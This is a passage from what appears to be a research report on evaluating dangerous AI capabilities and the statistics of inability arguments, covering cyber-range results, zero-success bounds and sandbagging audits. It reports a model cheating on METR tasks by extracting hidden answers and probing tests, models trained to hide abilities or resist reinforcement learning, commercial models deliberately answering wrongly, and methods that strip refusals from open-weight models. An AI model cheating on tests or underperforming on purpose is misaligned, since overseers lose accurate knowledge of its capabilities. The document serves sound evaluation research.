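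The simulation left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that attackers in its ranges started with access to the network, met no active defenders or defensive tools, and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Experts had also arranged the ranges' flaws into a chain. AISI called The Last Ones a "small, weakly defended network", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. So 7% and 26% are lower bounds for that kind of network, and a well-defended company could be much harder to attack.

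AISI has since built a more demanding range called Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. AISI told the models to obtain an administrator credential for the research network, but planted no route to it and gave no hints.

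GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated fault in the testing infrastructure cut short a twelfth. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rate are 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. If the interrupted run counts as a failure, the lower limit for GPT-6 Astra falls to about 62%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range was not trivial. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

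These runs avoid several of the problems above. Nobody planted a route or guided the model, and AISI kept the internet off, so the model couldn't look anything up. The runs also independently support OpenAI's designation, because they test something close to the second Critical condition, which is carrying out a complete attack on a hardened target given a general goal.

AISI nevertheless lists important gaps. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to respond. One major Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A router configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still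 had no login details. The results therefore do not show whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". This holds for the Zero Energy range as AISI built it, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could make the models faster or more reliable. It may not hold for a real company, where alert staff and the Windows protection missing from the range could push the success rate below any that AISI measured. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest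 models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

### When the scoring rule decides the estimate

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on software tasks of different lengths. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

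| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The test did not observe whether the model could have solved the tasks honestly, so each rule fills that gap with an assumption. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that it could not, counting them as successes assumes that it could, and leaving them out assumes that the tasks on which it cheated were otherwise like the rest. Leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval becomes so wide. More runs wouldn't show which rule is right, so this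 is a case of partial identification.

The standard rule suits a lower bound because it gives credit only for apparently honest work. The bound still depends on METR having caught the cheating, since every undetected cheat raises the figure. Anyone making an inability argument has to allow for the figure being too low, because the model might have done better if it had tried to solve the tasks properly. METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

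Measuring these capabilities has not become easier since. METR's update of 20 November 2026 is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can check is therefore a poor guide to how well a model does work that needs judgement.

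The figures also depend on the human times used to rate the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A steady trend is useful for forecasting, but an error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of a fixed capability threshold.

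## How much do repeated failures rule out?

An inability argument relies on a model's failures, but no number of failures can prove that the model would never succeed. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. However, a series of trials without a single success does exclude some success rates, and simple arithmetic shows which ones.

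### From zero successes to an upper bound

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of success on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate *u* at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When *u* is small, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *u* is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 requests. For that many trials, the exact bound is 0.57% and the rule of three gives 0.58%.

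Regulators require drug companies to use the same rule to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. When a study reports zero events, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. In an AI evaluation, the number of patients corresponds to *n*, and the thoroughness of the search corresponds to elicitation.

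A bound of 0.57% per trial sounds reassuring, but an attacker can often try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. After zero successes in 520 trials, the upper bounds are:

| Attempts the actor can make | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.57% |
| 10 | up to 5.6% |
| 50 | up to 25% |
| 100 | up to 44% |
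| 500 | up to 94% |

The last figure follows from the definition of the bound, which is the success rate at which 520 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. A record of no successes therefore cannot rule out success by an actor who can try about as often as the testers did. To show that an actor with 500 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, testers need about 14,200 trials without a success, and to show at most a 1% chance they need about 149,000. A safety case that reports a bound per trial should also state how many attempts an actor could make.

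The 94% is a worst case, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper bound can backfire when an analyst uses it in later calculations. A forecast needs a prior, which is a belief about the success rate before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance of at least one success in 500 new attempts is 500/1021, or 49%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, gives 29%. The upper bound suits an inability argument because the developer has the burden of proof. An estimate of expected harm needs the forecast, and the analyst should base the prior on real information, such as how similar models have done.

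These figures bound the success rate in the test, which may be lower than the rate the actor could attain with better elicitation. If the test elicited at least half of the attainable rate, the bound per trial doubles to about 1.15%. If it may have elicited as little as 1%, the bound rises to about 57%. More trials can compensate if the share elicited has a known minimum. With a minimum of 1%, 52,000 trials without a success bring the bound back down to 0.58%. If the share could be zero, for instance because the model might refuse every time, no number of trials sets any bound.

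### How far a clean record should change a belief

A decision-maker may also want to know how much a clean record should reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result is under two hypotheses.

Take a hypothesis that the model is dangerous and another that it is acceptable. Let *q₁* be the chance that one run of the test procedure succeeds against a dangerous model, and *q₀* the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The chance of a failed run is then 1 − q₁ for the dangerous model and 1 − q₀ for the acceptable one. For *n* independent failed runs,

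likelihood ratio = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

The new odds of danger are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds of danger.

Suppose a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. A single failed run then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of evidence against danger. It would lower a 50% probability of danger to 10%.

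If the procedure succeeds against acceptable models 85% of the time, the ratio for a failed run is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Five failed runs give a combined ratio of about 0.13, or 2.92 bits, which is slightly less evidence than one failed run of the first procedure provides. Both procedures succeed against dangerous models 90% of the time, but failures of the second reveal little because it succeeds against almost any model, perhaps because the scorer counts harmless answers as harmful.

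The same formula covers benchmarks, where each prompt is a run. The first two rows below use Kaur's comparison between a dangerous rate and half that rate:

| Procedure | Failed runs | *q₁* | *q₀* | Odds of danger fall by a factor of | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, common harm | 520 | 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 | 3.78 |
| Benchmark, rare harm | 520 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| Expert campaign | 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 3.17 |
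| Expert campaign | 5 | 90% | 85% | 7.6 | 2.92 |

The benchmark works well for the common harm but poorly for the rare one. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance, so a result with no harmful answers hardly distinguishes them. At these rates, the benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match one run of the better campaign.

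Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. A clean record is the strongest benchmark evidence for safety, so its likelihood ratio sets the ceiling in that direction. If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean record can't halve the odds of danger when the dangerous rate is below about 0.0014%. Rescoring or combining the same answers can't raise the ceiling, because it adds no information about the model.

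The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. The regulator then needs the odds of danger to fall by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean prompts at a dangerous rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%. Three failed runs of the 90%-against-10% procedure would also be enough.

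The arithmetic is correct, but Kaur assumed the harm rates and chose the campaign rates only as illustrations. Measuring *q₁* requires a positive control, and *q₀* is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everybody agrees is acceptable. A measured *q₁* may also become outdated. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which the tests' detection rate drops to 10% above a certain level of danger, and the estimated danger then falls increasingly far below the true level. If *q₁* in the better campaign fell from 90% to 20%, a failed run would cut the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.1.

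Kaur also claims that a clean record can be stronger evidence than one observed failure of safety. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, 520 prompts with no harmful answers provide 1.4 times as many bits of evidence as 520 prompts with one. But Kaur acknowledges in the preprint that both results favour the safer hypothesis, because a dangerous model would have given about five harmful answers. This comparison can matter for a claim that a new model is half as harmful as the old one. It has little relevance to an inability argument, which a single genuine and repeatable success refutes.

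### Testing for absence

A developer who claims that a capability is absent has to specify what success rate counts as absent. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The test assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold *p₀*, and the developer may conclude that the rate is lower only if so few successes would be improbable at *p₀*.

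With a threshold of 1% and a 5% error rate, the developer needs 299 trials without a success, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If the plan allows one success, the developer needs 473 trials. The larger test has more statistical power, which is the chance of reaching the right conclusion when the rate really is low. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the 299-trial test 74% of the time and the 473-trial test 92% of the time.

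With only 100 trials, the test could not support the claim, since a model right at the threshold would have a 37% chance of failing every trial. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their conclusions may well be right, but the evaluations had too little data to support them at those thresholds.

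Testers would like to stop once the result is clear, and they may be tempted to continue when it is disappointing. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one success. For a model with a true success rate of exactly 1%, this raises the chance of a wrong "absent" verdict from 5% to about 7.6%, because the model gets a second chance to pass.

A sequential test fixes its stopping rule in advance, so the tester can check the results after every trial and still limit the chance of a false conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after each trial. To compare a rate of 0.1% with the 1% threshold, the tester starts the ratio at 1, multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.1 after each success. The tester can declare the capability absent when the ratio reaches 20.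 If the true rate is 1% or more, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how many trials are run. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer samples, relies on the same kind of guarantee.

With these figures, a run with no successes can stop after 332 trials, 30% fewer than the 473 in the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% in the number of trials when the capability is absent. A single success adds about 254 to the number of failures needed for a verdict.

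Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to be wrong. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and the ten tests are independent with a 5% error rate each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will wrongly clear the model. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.5% per test. To be cleared, the model must then fail 528 trials in a row for each capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which considers the strength of all the results together and is usually less demanding.

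Whether a developer needs a correction depends on how it uses the test results. If it releases the model only after the model passes all ten tests, it will wrongly approve a dangerous model only if the tests miss every dangerous capability the model has, and the chance of that is already at most 5%. The correction matters if the developer removes a safeguard for each test the model passes, because a single error could then remove a safeguard that is needed.

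### What counts as one trial

Many benchmarks consist of variations on a modest number of templates. A model that fails one prompt is then likely to fail the others from the same template, so 520 prompts contain less information than 520 independent trials. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the average number of prompts per template, and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts give as much information as about 274 independent ones. Using 274 in the formula for zero successes raises the bound from 0.57% to 1.1%.

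Kaur cautions that this last step is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own success rate. For the same figures, that model gives a bound of about 0.8%, so the approximation is somewhat too pessimistic here. If the correlation is 1, every prompt from a template gives the same result, and both methods give the bound for 52 trials, which is 5.6%.

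Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model from 2023, covers 328 prompts, four of which produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The rate per response matters for deployment, because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the card. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such documents, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate.

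In expert red-teaming, someone who sends 100 prompts usually chooses each one based on the previous replies, so a bad idea at the start can spoil all the later attempts. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and use nothing from the first.

A few failed campaigns are weak evidence on their own. After one failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next campaign would succeed is 95%. Ten failures lower the bound to 26%, and getting it below 10% takes 29, which is probably more campaigns than a developer would pay for. A few failures can provide strong evidence, as in Kaur's example, but only if a positive control has shown that the procedure usually succeeds against a dangerous model.

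The prompts within a campaign can still provide some statistical evidence. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes tests based on e-values, which control the error rate even if the tester chooses each prompt after seeing the previous results. To test the claim that every prompt an expert sends has at least a 1% chance of success, given what came before, the tester makes a series of bets on failure. The odds would be fair for a 1% chance of success, so each failure multiplies the stake by 1/0.99 and a success loses all of it. If the claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold.

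After 299 failures in a row, the stake has grown twentyfold, so the tester can reject the claim, just as with independent trials. But this conclusion covers only the prompts this expert sent. Another expert might start with a better idea, so a claim about what experts can get from the model should still treat each campaign as one trial.

### When a rate per prompt is the wrong quantity

Jo and Wilson argue that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability is. The zero-success formula presupposes that capability is a fixed chance of success, which each trial samples. That theory is reasonable for an actor who sends many similar requests and hopes one gets through, but it fits much less well for an actor who searches for a method.

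If the testers try each of 520 prompts once, the 0.57% bound applies to the average success rate across the pool the prompts came from. A rate of 0.57% could mean that every prompt in the pool works once in 174 tries, or that one prompt in 174 works every time. Such a test can't distinguish the two cases, but an attacker would have to keep trying in the first, while anyone who found a working prompt in the second could reuse it and share it with others.

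Testers can distinguish the two pools by trying each prompt many times. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate how success rates vary across problems, then predict how many problems a model would solve with far more attempts than the testers made. They give extra attempts to the hardest problems, because results at large numbers of attempts depend on those. When checked against 10,000 attempts per problem, their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

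The method is of little use when every attempt fails, though, because the best-fitting success rate is then zero. It also assumes that each attempt starts afresh. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after an error message, but AI agents normally work this way when carrying out a cyberattack.

Testers can learn more from failed attempts if they look at the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible answer, including answers it doesn't give in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to measure how close each query came to producing a specific harmful answer about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted a curve to the ten highest-scoring queries and extended it to predict how high the most dangerous query in a much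 larger set would score.

One study used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. Such forecasts are useful for estimating how often a deployed model will give away a known piece of information. They assume that users' queries resemble the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. The main experiments also require testers to write down the harmful answer in advance, which they usually can't do for a long cyberattack on an unfamiliar network.

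When a model fails every instance of a task for the same reason, repeating the test may not reveal that reason. The model may lack a necessary skill, or the test environment may be missing a tool that every solution needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that before a test there is a 50% chance that a model is incapable, a 45% chance that it is capable and would succeed in 40% of runs, and a 5% chance that it is capable but something in the test blocks every run. Twenty failures almost rule out the second possibility, because the chance of such a model failing 20 times in a row is 0.6^20, or about 0.00004. The chance that the model is capable but blocked rises from 5% to 9%. It is still 9% after 10,000 failures, because an incapable model and a blocked one both fail every time.

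The obstacle may disappear all at once, as it did in Barnett and Thiergart's example when GPT-4 Turbo was given a new scaffold. Evaluators could not have predicted this from any number of extra runs with the old scaffold. For an inability argument, trying to get past the obstacle with different tools, a different team or further training is therefore far more informative than running the same set-up again.

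Even a varied set of tests supports a general claim only if the tested tasks are closely enough related to the untested ones. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when results on some members of a family of tasks can guarantee performance on the whole family. In one setting it analyses, tasks come from several environments, and the number of tests needed depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ. A developer whose tests cover only web servers would have to show that these resemble industrial control systems closely enough before drawing any conclusion about industrial control systems.

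Testers can often spot a shared cause by reading the failed runs. If 500 runs all stop at the same error message, they provide about as much evidence of inability as one run, and the testers should fix the error and rerun the test.

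## Is a low score weak ability, weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance?

Reading the failed runs shows where a model stopped, but often not why. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but need better instructions, more tools or a larger budget than the testers gave it. It may also be holding back, either openly by refusing or covertly by sandbagging. In the equation y = c × e, weak ability is a low *c*, and the other explanations are a low *e*.

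Testers can change the test and see whether the score moves. If only one explanation applied at a time, they would expect roughly these results:

| Change to the test | Weak ability | Weak elicitation | Refusal | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, more tools, larger budget | Little change | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| Training the model not to refuse | Little change | Little change | Rise | Little change |
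| Training on a few correct solutions | Small rise | Rise | Rise | Large rise |

Experiments support only parts of this pattern. The bottom row is the most problematic, because training on correct solutions can raise almost any model's score.

### What better elicitation adds

Training on a single worked example can noticeably improve a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. In the AISI-led study *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several ordinary models on one correct solution to a test task. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, gained 10 percentage points on a set of reasoning problems. It gained the same 10 points when the example was a programming problem instead, so the training probably improved how the model approached the reasoning problems rather than what it knew about them. Another ordinary model gained 10 points on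 difficult science questions.

Some gains of this kind don't reveal an ability. Most of the models improved to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after one example, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had seen.

Changes to the prompt had less predictable effects. The testers tried 16 general instructions, including Bible verses and requests to underperform, and some apparently irrelevant ones raised the scores of ordinary models. Picking the highest score from many prompts also creates an upward bias. Suppose a model's true score is 50% under every prompt, and testers try 16 prompts, each on a fresh set of 100 questions. By luck alone, the best prompt will score about 59% on average. Testers can remove this bias by rerunning the best prompt on new questions.

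Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025, it gave the model a web browser and trained it further on biology tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The training substantially raised the scores on many biology tests. In cybersecurity, a brief trial of new scaffolding and of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example solutions, brought very little improvement. A new scaffold had helped GPT-4 Turbo a great deal, so how much a method helps one model is a poor guide to how much it will help another.

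### How to read a budget curve

Testers can show the effect of a larger budget by plotting the score against the money, tokens or attempts they allowed. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks at $10 per task, 20% at $100 and 30% at $1,000. An actor who can spend $1,000 per task can use the model to solve at least 30% of them. If the trend continues, an actor with $10,000 per task will solve 40%, but the curve could level off at 31% or become steeper. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the results don't establish an upper limit on the capability.

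If the scores were 29%, 30% and 30% instead, the curve would suggest that more elicitation of the same kind gains little. That plateau would apply only to the method and range tested. Scores with a different scaffold might start higher and keep rising. Refusal or sandbagging can also flatten a curve.

Published curves for dangerous capabilities are incomplete. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method under a non-disclosure agreement and made a high-urgency recommendation that the company provide such curves for its biology and cybersecurity tests. OpenAI provided them for one test, of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Several copies of the model answered each question independently, and the most common answer counted as the final answer. Adding more copies did not improve the score.

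Wallace and colleagues reasonably conclude that voting of this kind is not an effective way to draw out the model's ability. But a flat voting curve is little evidence of what an attacker who can recognise a success could achieve. Suppose a model gets the right answer 60% of the time on half the tasks and 40% of the time on the other half, and always gives the same wrong answer to a given task. With five votes, the majority is right 68% of the time on the easier half and 32% on the harder half. The average is 50%, the same as with one vote, and it stays there however many votes the testers add. But if the task is to write an exploit and the attacker can see whether it works, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 96% on average. To assess the risk from such an attacker, the testers need to plot how the chance of at least one success changes with the number of attempts.

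### Tests with refusals removed

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures how much capability a model's refusals mask by testing the model before and after removing them. It works on open-weight models and can remove refusals in two ways. One is to fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The other, called refusal ablation, requires no training. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

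The toolkit tests willingness with 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an AI grader decides whether the model complied. It tests knowledge with a separate set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. For each of these, the toolkit records whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most likely as the start of its answer. This yields an answer even when the model would have refused, so refusals can't lower the knowledge score.

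The low compliance of Meta's original Llama 3 models was not evidence that they lacked biology knowledge. They typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, but with up to 95% after their refusals were removed. Their scores on the biology knowledge questions hardly changed, and ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

Removing refusals can also damage a model. Fine-tuning them away lowered the rated quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the damage did not show up in multiple-choice scores. Refusal ablation left the quality about the same. If the fine-tuned model gets a low score, the fine-tuning may be partly responsible, so testers should run that model on harmless tasks that the original could do.

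OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows how this kind of test can separate refusal from weak ability. On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its ability. Wallace and colleagues trained a version that refused close to 0% of the time, and found that this training need not reduce the model's general abilities. After the full biology training, the model scored above the human experts on the same test.

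ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. Its questions are harmless, and the model rarely refused them. OpenAI had removed the few refusals, given the model a browser and trained it on real protocols with errors inserted, but it still fell short of the experts. This failure is therefore much better evidence of weak ability.

METR had asked OpenAI to specify which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. In response, OpenAI published several results for a version of its model trained only not to refuse. Comparing the released model with this version shows the effect of refusals, and comparing this version with the fully trained one shows what the browser and biology training added. OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models in its comparison the same training, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them.

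### Auditing models that hide an ability

A model that hides an ability by making plausible mistakes may go undetected in all these tests. Taylor and colleagues trained two such models not to refuse. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities did not appear and most scores got worse. This method had sometimes worked in earlier experiments, often by using training requests much closer to the test questions.

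Researchers can check a method of finding hidden abilities by trying it on a model they know is hiding one. In *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained a strong model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They could use the password to see what the model could do, then test whether the ability could be recovered without it. Fine-tuning on a few correct solutions usually recovered it. Jang, Falck and colleagues report in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that reinforcement learning largely succeeded too.

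AISI's auditing game was a harder test, because the auditors did not know which models were hiding something. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The percentages are the probabilities the blue team gave that each model was sandbagging:

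| Model | What the red team had made | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its ability only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

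The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified two and a half correctly on average. In the first phase, the team even concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. The team probably exaggerated some of its probabilities, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

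Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate the answers of a real 8-billion-parameter one, so its mistakes looked like those of an honest, weaker model. In an earlier trial game, the sandbaggers were simpler, and some made obviously intentional mistakes. The blue team caught one of the two and raised no false alarms. In the final game, the honest models' odd habits also misled the blue team. It rightly suspected Oak after a change of prompt raised its hacking score by 8 points, but the best of many prompts can raise a score that much by luck.

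The blue team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it repeatedly on one correct solution to each task, written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The blue team ran out of time to do the same for Oak's hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training on a different task worked for Cedar but not for Oak. A developer therefore can't assume that training a model on harmless programming problems would reveal a hidden hacking ability.

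Recovering an ability was easier than proving that the model had hidden it. A single example also raised the scores of honest models such as Baobab, whose 10-point gain on science questions kept the auditors suspicious of it. The difficulty of proving concealment matters less for an inability argument, which needs to establish what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier failures. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the training gain overstated what Oak had hidden. An attacker who could carry out the same training would still get the full 35 points, so a safety case should count all of them.

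The game involved one blue team, and both sandbaggers in its final round came from the same original model. The result shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they would fail on other models.

### When nobody can supply a correct solution

The one-example method depends on having a correct solution. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to write one, and for an open-ended task even experts may not agree on what counts as a good solution. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts, but if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reinforce.

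Jang and colleagues use the term "exploration hacking" for when a model deliberately limits what it tries in order to influence its training. They trained 14-billion-parameter models to underperform on certain tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the ability. One model normally passed about 65% of its programming tests, but only about 20% when the context suggested a safety evaluation. During reinforcement learning, the score in that context stayed flat for a version strongly trained to hide its ability, but rose to two or three times its starting level for a more weakly trained version.

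Another experiment simulated OpenAI's biology set-up, with a search tool and rewards for correct answers. The original model improved with this training. A version trained to underperform improved when there was no sign of an evaluation, but got worse when there was one. A developer could therefore show that its reinforcement learning works on a model that isn't sandbagging and still fail to recover the same ability from one that is.

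Supervised fine-tuning recovered performance that reinforcement learning had not. On the biology questions, ten training steps on correct examples raised the sandbagging model's accuracy from 80% to 98%, the same level the honest model reached after reinforcement learning. On the programming tasks, about 100 steps were enough even for the strongly trained version. The programming examples were high-scoring solutions from a much smaller model. Training on a weaker model's solutions may therefore sometimes work, if that model can solve some of the tasks and the tester can tell which solutions are right.

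These sandbaggers were also easier to detect than Cedar. An AI monitor given only their final answers reliably distinguished them from honest, weaker models. They followed a deliberate strategy and described it in their written reasoning, whereas Cedar simply reproduced a weaker model's answers.

Adding random noise to a model's weights has given mixed results as a way to detect sandbagging. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may raise a sandbagger's by disrupting whatever causes it to fail. Jang and colleagues saw a temporary improvement in their sandbagger. In AISI's models, the best noisy version scored on average 9% higher than the normal version on tasks where the model was hiding ability, and 4% higher on other tasks. A difference that small would be hard to use when evaluators don't know which tasks a model is sandbagging.

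### Would a model hide an ability by itself?

Training a model to hide an ability realistically imitates a developer who sets out to fool evaluators. It is less clear that it resembles a model that starts hiding an ability by itself. Such a model may have to work out that it is being tested, what a high score would lead to, and which mistakes would look natural. Some of this may appear in its written reasoning, where a monitor could find it. Cedar needed no such reasoning, so the auditing game may make today's sandbagging look harder to spot than it is. But a model with a reason to hide an ability might also adapt to attempts to recover it, so the success of training on one example may overstate how easily hidden abilities can be recovered.

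Jang and colleagues also examined leading commercial models that nobody had trained to sandbag. When told little more than that they were in training, most models answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid spreading dangerous information. The deliberate wrong answers count as sandbagging, even though the motive is caution. They also make sandbagging harder to separate from refusal, since a developer who removes only explicit refusals may leave these wrong answers in place. Taylor and colleagues warn that training against explicit refusals could turn them into hidden underperformance.

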